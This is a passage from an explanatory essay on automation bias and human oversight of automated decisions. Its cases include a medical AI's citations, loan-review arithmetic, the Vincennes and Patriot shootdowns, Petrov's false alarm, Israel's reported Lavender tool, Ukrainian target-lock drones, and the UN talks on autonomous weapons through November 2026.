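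Chanda and colleagues compared physicians' decisions when CORA's citations seemed to support its answer and when they did not. When CORA corrected a physician's mistake, the physician accepted the correction in 76.9 per cent of cases if at least one citation seemed to support it, and in 34 per cent if none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician rejected CORA's answer in 34.8 per cent of cases if at least one citation seemed to support it, and in 92 per cent if none did. The last two figures are based on 23 and 25 decisions, respectively. The physicians themselves judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer, and those who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it.

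CORA was right about 93 per cent of the time when its citations seemed to support its answer and 66 per cent when they did not, so citations were a useful signal overall. But they were dangerous in the minority of cases where a source appeared to back a wrong answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It adds that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. An explanation is therefore most likely to help if it points the reviewer to something she can check quickly, such as the applicant's date of birth.

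A machine can also state its confidence, but this made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis either. In the aircraft test, cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it described the adviser as still in testing. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response was sensible, but a general description of an adviser cannot reveal which of its recommendations are wrong. A confidence figure for each recommendation could, provided the figure is not high for the wrong ones.

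Forced pauses give people time to look at the evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure made people rely too much on decision aids, so there is reason to expect some benefit. A 30-second pause for each of 10,000 loans adds about 83 hours of review time. If the pauses raised the share of errors caught from 30 to 50 per cent without affecting anything else, they would prevent 100 more errors, at about 50 minutes each. They would prevent no more errors if reviewers didn't use the time to look at the evidence.

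Planting test cases is a way to measure how well a reviewer is doing with little extra work. If the bank mixes 100 fictitious applications with known errors into the 10,000 real ones, it adds 1 per cent to her workload. If she catches 30, her true catch rate is probably between 21 and 39 per cent. The bank also needs to plant sound recommendations, or check a sample of the recommendations she overturned, to estimate how many errors she adds.

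Seeing occasional mistakes might also keep reviewers alert. Kahn and colleagues quote a review that found more automation bias when aids were constantly accurate than when their accuracy varied. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on a program after seeing it repeat a mistake, so too many planted errors could lead a reviewer to overturn more of the program's sound recommendations.

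A second reviewer's value depends on who can overturn a recommendation. Suppose each reviewer overturns 2 per cent of correct recommendations, and their mistakes are independent.

| Who can overturn the program | Errors if each catches 90% | Errors if each catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 240 | 540 |
| Either of two reviewers | 381 | 621 |
| Two reviewers, only if they agree | 99 | 459 |

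If either reviewer alone can overturn the program, adding the second makes things worse, because among the decisions the first would leave alone, the second overturns more right ones than wrong ones. If both have to agree, they almost never overturn a right decision, and the second reviewer only needs to see the cases that the first wants to overturn, which is 640 of the 10,000 for the better reviewers. Allegheny County had a rule of this kind that required a supervisor to approve any decision not to investigate a "mandatory" call. Such a rule can also discourage a busy worker from challenging the program at all.

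Two people watching the same machine rarely make independent mistakes. In the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, two-person crews missed as many events that the automated aid failed to announce, and followed as many of its wrong instructions, as people working alone. Each member may have relied on the other, or both may have relied on the aid.

Breast cancer screening can keep the radiologist's judgement separate from the AI's. Two radiologists often read each mammogram, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an arrangement in which AI replaces one of them as an independent reader. The AI's result cannot influence the remaining radiologist if she gives her own before seeing it. The hospital needs one human reading instead of two, but a person still has to examine every image in full.

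## Where people stand in the sequence from detection to strike

Unlike a bank's wrong refusal, a missile strike cannot be reversed, so any check has to come before the impact. Armed forces put this check at different points, sometimes so early that the person responsible never sees the target.

### The steps of a strike

Armies divide up the work in various ways, but seven steps are enough to compare most weapons.

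| Step | What a machine can do | What a person can still find out or change |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pick out objects by radar, camera or radio signals | Where the sensors look, and whether one has a known fault |
| Identify | Match speed, shape or radio codes with stored types | Context, such as flight schedules or who lives in a building |
| Select | Rank possible targets and match them with weapons | Which targets to leave alone |
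| Authorise | Apply a rule that someone set earlier | Refuse, or wait for more information |
| Engage | Launch and steer the weapon | The time, the direction of attack and the size of the warhead |
| Abort | Break off if it loses the target | Call off the attack, given a link and enough time |
| Assess | Compare pictures from before and after | Whether the target was what people thought it was |

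As with the pipeline robot, an error at one step carries over to the next. An officer who authorises an attack on a "hostile jet" may apply the rules for hostile jets perfectly and still kill the passengers of a misidentified airliner. To prevent that, she has to check the aircraft's identity again, which takes time and information other than the label.

An operator can abort an attack only if she has an abort button, time before impact and a working link to the weapon. She also needs to learn something she did not know when she fired, or she has no reason to change her mind.

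### Four kinds of weapon

The crew of a remotely piloted drone, such as the American Reaper, can watch a house for hours from a base thousands of kilometres away. If they fire a laser-guided missile and a child then walks into view, they may still be able to steer the missile into an empty field. But they depend on a radio link that a capable enemy can jam.

Air-defence crews have much less time. Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars*, by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

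A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Many types send video to an operator, who picks the target. The Israeli Harpy instead searches for radar signals and dives on the source by itself. The people who launch it choose the area and the time, but not the radar it attacks.

The fourth kind is common in Ukraine. An operator flies the drone and marks a target on the video feed, and software completes the attack if the link fails.

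| Weapon | Last decision that needs a person | Power to call off the attack | What the arrangement gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | To fire at this target | Until shortly before impact | Time to verify; the crew's safety | Resistance to jamming |
| Air defence in automatic mode | To switch the mode on | For a few seconds | Reaction time | Most of the chance to verify |
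| Harpy | To launch it into this area | None once it is hunting alone | Independence from a link | Any check of the individual target |
| Drone with target lock | To mark this target | Until the link fails | Resistance to jamming in the last stretch | The power to call it off |

Harpy, and Patriot in its automatic mode, are autonomous weapon systems in the sense used here because they select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone that only pursues the target its operator marked is not an autonomous weapon system in this sense, because the operator selected the target. However, an operator who loses the link to the drone has no more control over the attack than the people who launched a Harpy.

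### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had just taken off on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft automatically but left the crew to identify them. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's recordings with the crew's testimony.

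The first mistake came at the identification step. Aircraft carry transponders, radios that answer a query with a code. The ship picked up a military code that its crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and a crew member attributed it to the airliner, which was sending only a civilian code. He had aimed his query at the airport, and because the equipment did not follow moving targets automatically, the query stayed aimed there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The military code may have come from a military plane on the ground.

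The second mistake concerned altitude. When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, another crew member began to report that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, although his own display showed it climbing. Shortly before the launch, it was at about 12,000 feet and 380 knots according to the recordings, but one crew member remembered 7,800 feet and 445 knots. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure of an attacking F-14 that he unconsciously made the data fit. The investigators also thought he might have confused the altitude with the distance, which was falling.

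The captain's air-defence adviser passed these reports on without checking the display in front of him. The captain, Will Rogers, was following the gun battle on large screens that could not show altitude. He first heard of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He turned down his adviser's request to fire at 20 miles because the supposed fighter was not emitting radar signals. The reports of a descent reached him only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

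Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the combat system's data alone. Fogarty's superiors disagreed with each other about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist thought the last altitude report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He thought the lack of time mattered more. If Crist was right, an arrow on the screen showing whether an aircraft is climbing might have saved the airliner. Crowe also wanted the Navy to consider such a display, though it would not have given the captain the extra time that, on Crowe's view, he needed.

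All three officers were judging the conduct of their own forces, and Fogarty and Crowe found nobody culpable. Their account of the errors is more convincing than their verdict on blame, because they published recordings that contradicted their own crew.

Another American ship, USS Sides, was about 18 miles away. Its captain also noted that the aircraft was at about 11,000 feet, and judged it no threat. But the aircraft was not flying towards him, and he was not exchanging fire with gunboats.

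### The Patriot shootdowns

The Vincennes crew would have done better to trust the machine's data. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews trusted their system's wrong classifications and shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as Patriot's own. The classification rules covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and a jet descending to land matched the rules. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit, so it did not answer the battery's coded query. The battery had not loaded a second set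 of codes that all allied aircraft used.

The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a real anti-radiation missile might have killed them while they waited. They also had few ways to check the computer's classification, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

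After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. When a battery reported a ballistic missile, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only meant to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The reported missile was only electromagnetic interference, but the interceptor's seeker found an American F-18 and destroyed it.

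The commanders had added a human decision, but they tied it to a switch whose effect depended on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, a launch would have needed one more approval after the same order.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. He doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an F-18, since the system had shown them a ballistic missile.

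The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles did any damage. The allies flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the two shootdowns amounted to one in every 20,500 sorties. But they made up two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, which the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, even software that rarely makes a mistake can produce a dangerous share of false alarms.

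The Board thought the largely automatic procedure would suit a heavy missile attack, but it recommended more operator control when many friendly aircraft are in the sky. Hawley had argued in 1992 that Patriot's automatic mode was risky. He says the Army had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where far fewer objects can be mistaken for a target. By 2003, the Army had also cut crew training and was using less experienced operators. Hawley thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

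Moving the decision further up the chain of command caused the opposite problem. After Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before a unit can get permission, so Hawley thinks the order effectively put Patriot out of action. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

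### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when satellite data indicated that one and then several American nuclear missiles were on their way. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected from high clouds rather than the flames of a launch.

The story comes largely from what Petrov and a retired Soviet general said in the 1990s and later, rather than from a published inquiry. Petrov said he doubted the warning because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radars, which were independent of the satellites, had not confirmed the launches. The first reason was a judgement about likelihood, which no sensor could have supplied.

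Unlike the Patriot crews, he was also responsible for reporting an attack, not shooting at it, so his doubts led him to withhold a warning rather than hold fire. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so if he was wrong, there was still some time for radar to detect the attack.

Petrov rightly disbelieved a machine, and he is often cited as proof that a person should have the last word, but one case cannot show how often other people would do the same. The Vincennes crew also departed from what their instruments showed, and 290 people died. A general instruction to trust the machine, or to distrust it, would have helped in some of these cases and done harm in others. A second source of information could have helped in all of them, if someone had time to consult it. The adviser on the Vincennes needed only to look at his display, but the battery that shot down the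 Tornado lacked the links that might have identified the aircraft as friendly.

### Lavender and target recommendations

Software can also identify and select targets without controlling any weapon. A target-recommendation tool produces a name, a building or a position, and people then decide whether to attack. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* that the Israeli army had used such a tool, called Lavender, to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants.

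According to Israeli intelligence sources summarized in Fortune (2024), Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from data such as phone records, photos and social media connections. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. At one point as many as 37,000 people were on its list. The training data also included some civil defence workers, so the software may have learned to treat the habits of rescuers as signs of a militant.

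According to an article in The Conversation, another tool, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the army when people on the list returned home, often to their families. A mistaken identification could therefore endanger a whole household.

The sources said the army knew Lavender was right only about 90 per cent of the time. If that means one listed person in ten was not a militant, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people who were not militants. According to the *+972* passage reproduced in Longreads (2024), officers early in the war did not have to examine the raw intelligence or the reasons for a recommendation. One source said he usually spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man.

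This check would catch a woman whom the software had listed by mistake, but not a man listed by mistake, such as a baker or ambulance driver. It was quick enough that one officer, spending 20 seconds on each name, could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, the work would take more than 12,000 hours.

The army denied the central claims. In a statement published by the Guardian and reprinted in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

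The two accounts contradict each other on what the software did. Both could be partly true about the quality of review, because the army cited its directives and the sources described how officers behaved. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the army gives access to its systems.

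Another article in The Conversation calls Lavender a recommendation system but also takes it as evidence that autonomous warfare has arrived. By the usual definition, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon even if every allegation is true, because a person approved each strike and other people carried it out. Rules that apply only to autonomous weapons would therefore not cover it. The distinction may make little difference to a man on Lavender's list, because if the officer checks only his sex, the software has in effect decided that he is a militant. By contrast, a drone that strikes a tank marked by a person is carrying out that person's decision, even if it has no link to an operator at the time.

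### Jamming in Ukraine

Radio links let people change their minds late, but the enemy can attack those links. In Ukraine, Russian jamming cuts off satellite navigation, video and the control signal, often just before the drone reaches its target. Steep dives can also interrupt the connection, because the drone's antenna loses contact with the satellite.

Many Ukrainian drones therefore have a function called target lock. Once the operator has marked a target, the guidance software keeps following it and corrects the drone's course, even if the link to the operator fails. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, described the function in a Business Insider interview, which HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports. The Hornet strike drone has target lock, and a Ukrainian company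 sells a module, the TFL-1, that adds it to other drones.

Suppose a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour loses its link 500 metres from a parked truck. It flies alone for 18 seconds, long enough for a passer-by to walk 25 metres to the truck. The operator can't call off the attack and probably can't see the passer-by. Without target lock, the drone would probably miss, and the operator would have to send another or forgo the strike.

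As jammers reach further, the drone has to fly for longer without a link to its operator. If it lost the link 20 kilometres from the target, the same drone would have to fly alone for 12 minutes. By then the truck may have driven off, and the operator may never have been close enough to mark it. Software then has to find a target as well as follow it. Jamming can thus push designers who have automated engagement to automate identification and selection too, even if they would rather keep a person in charge of those steps.

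*Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russian Geran drones can now navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, which makes jamming satellite signals less effective against them. This helps a drone reach a place that someone has chosen, but does not mean that the drone chooses what to attack there.

Accounts differ on how far Ukraine has gone toward autonomy. Valle reported in June, in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026), that pilots still fly the drones by hand, while neural networks recognize objects and steer the last stretch. He added that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. Zhluktenko likewise says that people remain substantially involved in using the current systems, especially in choosing the target.

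But an expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that AI helps select and recognize targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian supply lines that Ukrainian drone units publicize. Another says that an operator guides the drone to an area, where it searches for the target by itself, and warns that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could make the drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians. These claims are compatible with Zhluktenko's if a person chooses the stretch of road and the type of vehicle, and the software chooses the truck. Nobody would have looked at the truck, but a commander could still describe this as having a human in the loop.

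The best-known operation is Spiderweb, in June 2025. Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft at their bases. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports Ukraine's statement that some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. The statement does not specify how many drones did so or whether an operator had already chosen each aircraft. Parked bombers on a military airfield are easy to recognize and have few civilians near them, so the same software would be riskier on a public road.

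These descriptions come mostly from soldiers, manufacturers and officials, who have reasons to promote the weapons and conceal their weaknesses. They include no figures on how often a drone finished an attack alone or hit something other than its intended target. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether target lock makes mistakes more often than a pilot with a flickering picture would.

Besides countering jamming, Ukraine hopes more autonomy will reduce the number of decisions each operator has to make, so that one person could control many drones against a larger army, UNIAN reports. This would leave the operator less time to check each target. A drone that needs no signal can also protect its operator, who can switch off a transmitter that might reveal his position.

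Both sides fly drones that resist jamming and keep a person involved, because the video and commands travel through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone instead of by radio. The operator can watch and call off the attack until the end, but the length of the fibre limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break.

A lost link also affects the last step, assessment. When jamming cuts the video, the operator does not see what the drone hit, so someone has to send a second drone or wait for other pictures. If nobody does, a mistaken strike can go into the records as a success, and the designers never learn that their software chose the wrong truck.

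## Rules on human control over weapons

No treaty specifies how much of an attack a person must decide, so a commander who chooses a stretch of road and lets a drone choose which truck to hit can claim to control the strike. Diplomats have been trying to settle this since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. International humanitarian law already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions. States disagree about what a person must know and do when a machine carries out the attack, and about whether a new treaty should specify this.

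### Three standards

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group rejected letting a machine apply force without any human control, and it also rejected having a person press a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation. In a 2016 briefing for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that such control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, enough time to judge and intervene, and someone who is accountable.

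A designer who follows this standard has to make sure that, before approving a strike, the drone's crew know what the software counts as a military truck, how often it is wrong and who else uses the road. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name from a target list, as one Israeli source described, would not meet the standard even though he approves every strike.

The US Department of Defense sets its own standard in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require them to control the weapon itself. US diplomats explained in Geneva in 2018 that no single level of judgment is appropriate for every weapon and situation. A commander who decides where, when and why to launch a drone may have exercised enough judgment,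 even if the drone then chooses which truck to attack.

The directive's requirements for designers mostly concern engineering. They must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Its controls must show what it is doing and let trained operators switch it off. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although some supervised defences against incoming missiles are exempt. The department can waive the review in urgent cases, and it can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

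The UN drafts combine the two ideas in "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It might be acceptable for a weapon to search for trucks unsupervised for an hour on an empty road near the front, but not on a road full of refugees. In September 2025, delegates were still debating what the phrase means, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a feminist peace group. A designer can build a screen that shows the weapon's status, but can't turn "appropriate" into a specification until someone describes the context.

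### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions to make "meaningful human control" more precise.

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects.

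Suppose the commander wants to destroy ammunition trucks but spare civilians. If a truck is carrying refugees and the drone attacks anyway, the drone fails the tracking condition, however accurate the strike. A drone that recognized the passengers and turned away would satisfy the condition, even if nobody were monitoring it.

The second Patriot shootdown in 2003 shows how tracing can fail, because the officer who readied the launchers apparently did not understand that they would fire.

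Under these conditions, an operator with a veto is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The theory is therefore useful to designers of very fast weapons, but it is hard to turn into a test. The commander, the soldiers he protects and the legal adviser may have different reasons, and a designer has to know whose reasons the weapon should track. An inspector also cannot easily establish how a drone would respond to every fact that might matter.

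### The draft of December 2025

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which is open to all 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), takes a more practical approach in its UN drafts. The 18 December version of its *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. This includes weapons whose target parameters were set by a person, such as a drone programmed to search for trucks.

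The draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, states should take several measures to ensure human judgement and control.

States should limit which types of targets a weapon can attack by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times. Suppose a group of drones watches a road that 50 civilian trucks use each hour, and the software mistakes one civilian truck in 200 for a military one. In 12 hours, it would misidentify about three of 600 civilian trucks. In one hour, it would misidentify an average of 0.25, or one truck in every four such missions. The commander can also predict traffic better for the next hour than for the next 12. If the drones could make only one attack, they could not destroy more than one truck by mistake, whatever their error rate.

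**Weapons could not significantly change their mission parameters without a person.** Drones that found no trucks on the road could not, on their own, extend the search to the next village or learn during the flight to treat vans as trucks. The draft specifically mentions real-time machine learning. But designers and lawyers would still have to decide which changes are "significant".

**Deactivation.** States should ensure that they can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself. A jammed drone could therefore comply by destroying itself after an hour, although nobody could call off an attack in the meantime. The second option lets states apply the measure to weapons without a radio link.

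Other measures would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects, and place it under a responsible chain of command in which a person assesses the legal obligations. States should also test weapons realistically, train operators and counter automation bias. The draft calls human judgement and control "needed", but uses the weaker "should" for the measures that would implement them.

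### The text adopted in September 2026

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. A majority supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions, according to diplomatic sources cited in the Reuters report *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). On the last evening the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The official date of adoption is 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

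The agreed definition is fairly broad. In the United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explained that it depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. He distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have picked themselves, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the machine chooses. The definition would cover Israel's Harpy, which looks for any radar in an area, but presumably not a Ukrainian drone that follows a truck its operator has marked, unless the drone could also choose targets itself.

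The safeguards lost much more. The table compares the December draft with what participants and observers reported about the adopted text.

| December 2025 draft | Reported change by the time of adoption |
|---|---|
| States must not manufacture, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law, except for limited training and countermeasures | The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |
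| A ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit | Brazil said the final text did not recognize this ban |
| The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters by itself | France listed limits on such changes among the missing elements |
| States review weapons again after significant modifications | France listed this as missing too |
| Safeguards apply to design, development and use | Human Rights Watch reported the removal of references to design and development |
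| Use must comply with international law in general | Human Rights Watch reported a narrower reference to humanitarian law |
| Commanders give due regard to ethical considerations | Human Rights Watch reported the removal of this reference |

The 3 September transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the reason for the first deletion. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have, so he left the subject to future negotiations. Armenia, which wanted safeguards on the transfer of such weapons, regretted the result.

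The limit on mission parameters may have survived until the final hours. On 4 September Turkey still referred to a paragraph on it, and insisted that the paragraph allowed a weapon to navigate and protect itself within parameters a person had authorized. A week later, at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's Review Conference, France said the limit was absent. If the group did drop it, the text lost the only measure that directly addressed machines that learn during an attack.

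The final text also does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Brazil complained at the same meeting that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every earlier version, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But the December draft contains none of these words, although it requires states to test weapons and anticipate their effects. By 3 September Armenia was welcoming the safeguards on reliability, so negotiators seem to have added at least that idea in 2026 and then removed it.

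The adopted text kept the reference to human judgement. Delegates describing the text repeatedly spoke of "control and human judgment", which, read literally, requires only the judgement to be human. Italy added that people can exercise both "directly or indirectly". This is close to the American standard, and the US delegation praised these paragraphs as a critical advance. A weapon that chooses its own targets could probably satisfy them if a commander had made an informed decision to use it.

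### The Review Conference

The adopted text is not binding. The Review Conference, which CCW parties hold every five years, was to decide the next step. It met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, and the talks ended early on 21 November.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiations on new rules. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements, and that different national interpretations could undermine the law.

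Russia told the September preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or bans. It agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to choose the form. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. According to Le Poidevin's sources, the United States had hardened its position over the previous six months and preferred something closer to guidelines than a treaty. India and Turkey supported that view. At the preparatory meeting, the US delegation asked for several more years of work and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law.

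The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted more than the September text contained. In a working paper, it recommended banning autonomous weapons that directly target people and restricting others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks (ICRC, 2026). A house becomes a military objective only if soldiers use it, which is much harder for a sensor to establish. The ICRC also wants a ban on weapons whose effects are unpredictable.

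Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single country can block a decision. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). They chose "elaborate" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Turkish news site Anews reports that the expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend a legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

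Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", but the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and criticized the exclusion of observers from many of the discussions.

According to Stop Killer Robots, more than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiating "an instrument", which need not be a treaty. Supporters of a treaty could take the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. But Singapore pointed out in September that a binding agreement would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out.

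### Dignity and the protection of civilians

Some opponents of autonomous weapons object to them no matter how accurate they become. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes. In his view, letting a machine decide who dies treats people as mere targets and violates their dignity.

Critics such as the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher reply that killing people with bombs and artillery does not respect their dignity either. A soldier who fires a shell at a map reference may know nothing about the people there. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the soldier still had to decide to kill, and could have refused. This answer works better against a machine that chooses among the people in a street than against a drone that hunts tanks, because the commander who launches the drone also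 decides to kill people he will never see. The ICRC's proposal makes a similar distinction between targeting people and targeting objects such as tanks, although attacks on tanks also kill their crews.

The argument about civilians depends more on what machines can do. To judge whether an attack is proportionate, a commander must compare the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage. Software may be able to count the people near a bridge, but the value of destroying the bridge depends on the plan for the next day's battle. A fighter trying to surrender may also look much like one taking aim.

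The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually obey the law better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself, and it does not act out of fear or revenge. Arkin cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians. He also argued that a machine need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", which Navy experts suspected had occurred aboard the *Vincennes*. He designed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each planned attack against a set of rules and blocks any attack that would break one.

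The governor can only apply its rules to the information it receives. The Patriot computer that classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile also followed its rules. If a software flaw makes one drone mistake ambulances for military trucks, every drone with the same program has that flaw, whereas a soldier who commits a crime in anger acts individually. But engineers can correct a whole fleet at once, which an army cannot do with its soldiers' anger.

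Arkin tested the idea in simulations, which do not show how a weapon would perform in a real city. He supported a moratorium until machines could match people's compliance with the law. He agrees with many campaigners about what armies should do today, but disagrees with them about whether better evidence should ever change that.

### Certification instead of control

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, has proposed "meaningful human certification" as an alternative to meaningful human control. She doubts that keeping a person in the final decision makes an attack safer, because people under time pressure choose wrong targets. Under her proposal, manufacturers would have to show through rigorous testing that a weapon identifies targets at least as well as people do, and people would certify the weapon before use.

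Her proposal fits the evidence on hurried approval. A crew with one minute to decide, like the one that shot down the Tornado, can add little to the computer's classification, whereas testers have months to evaluate the weapon. But to certify with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one object in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error. Those trials have to resemble the battlefield, where the enemy uses decoys and disguises to defeat the software. A major software update may make the results obsolete, so the loss of the December draft's passage on reviewing modifications matters even more for Cummings's approach than for the others.

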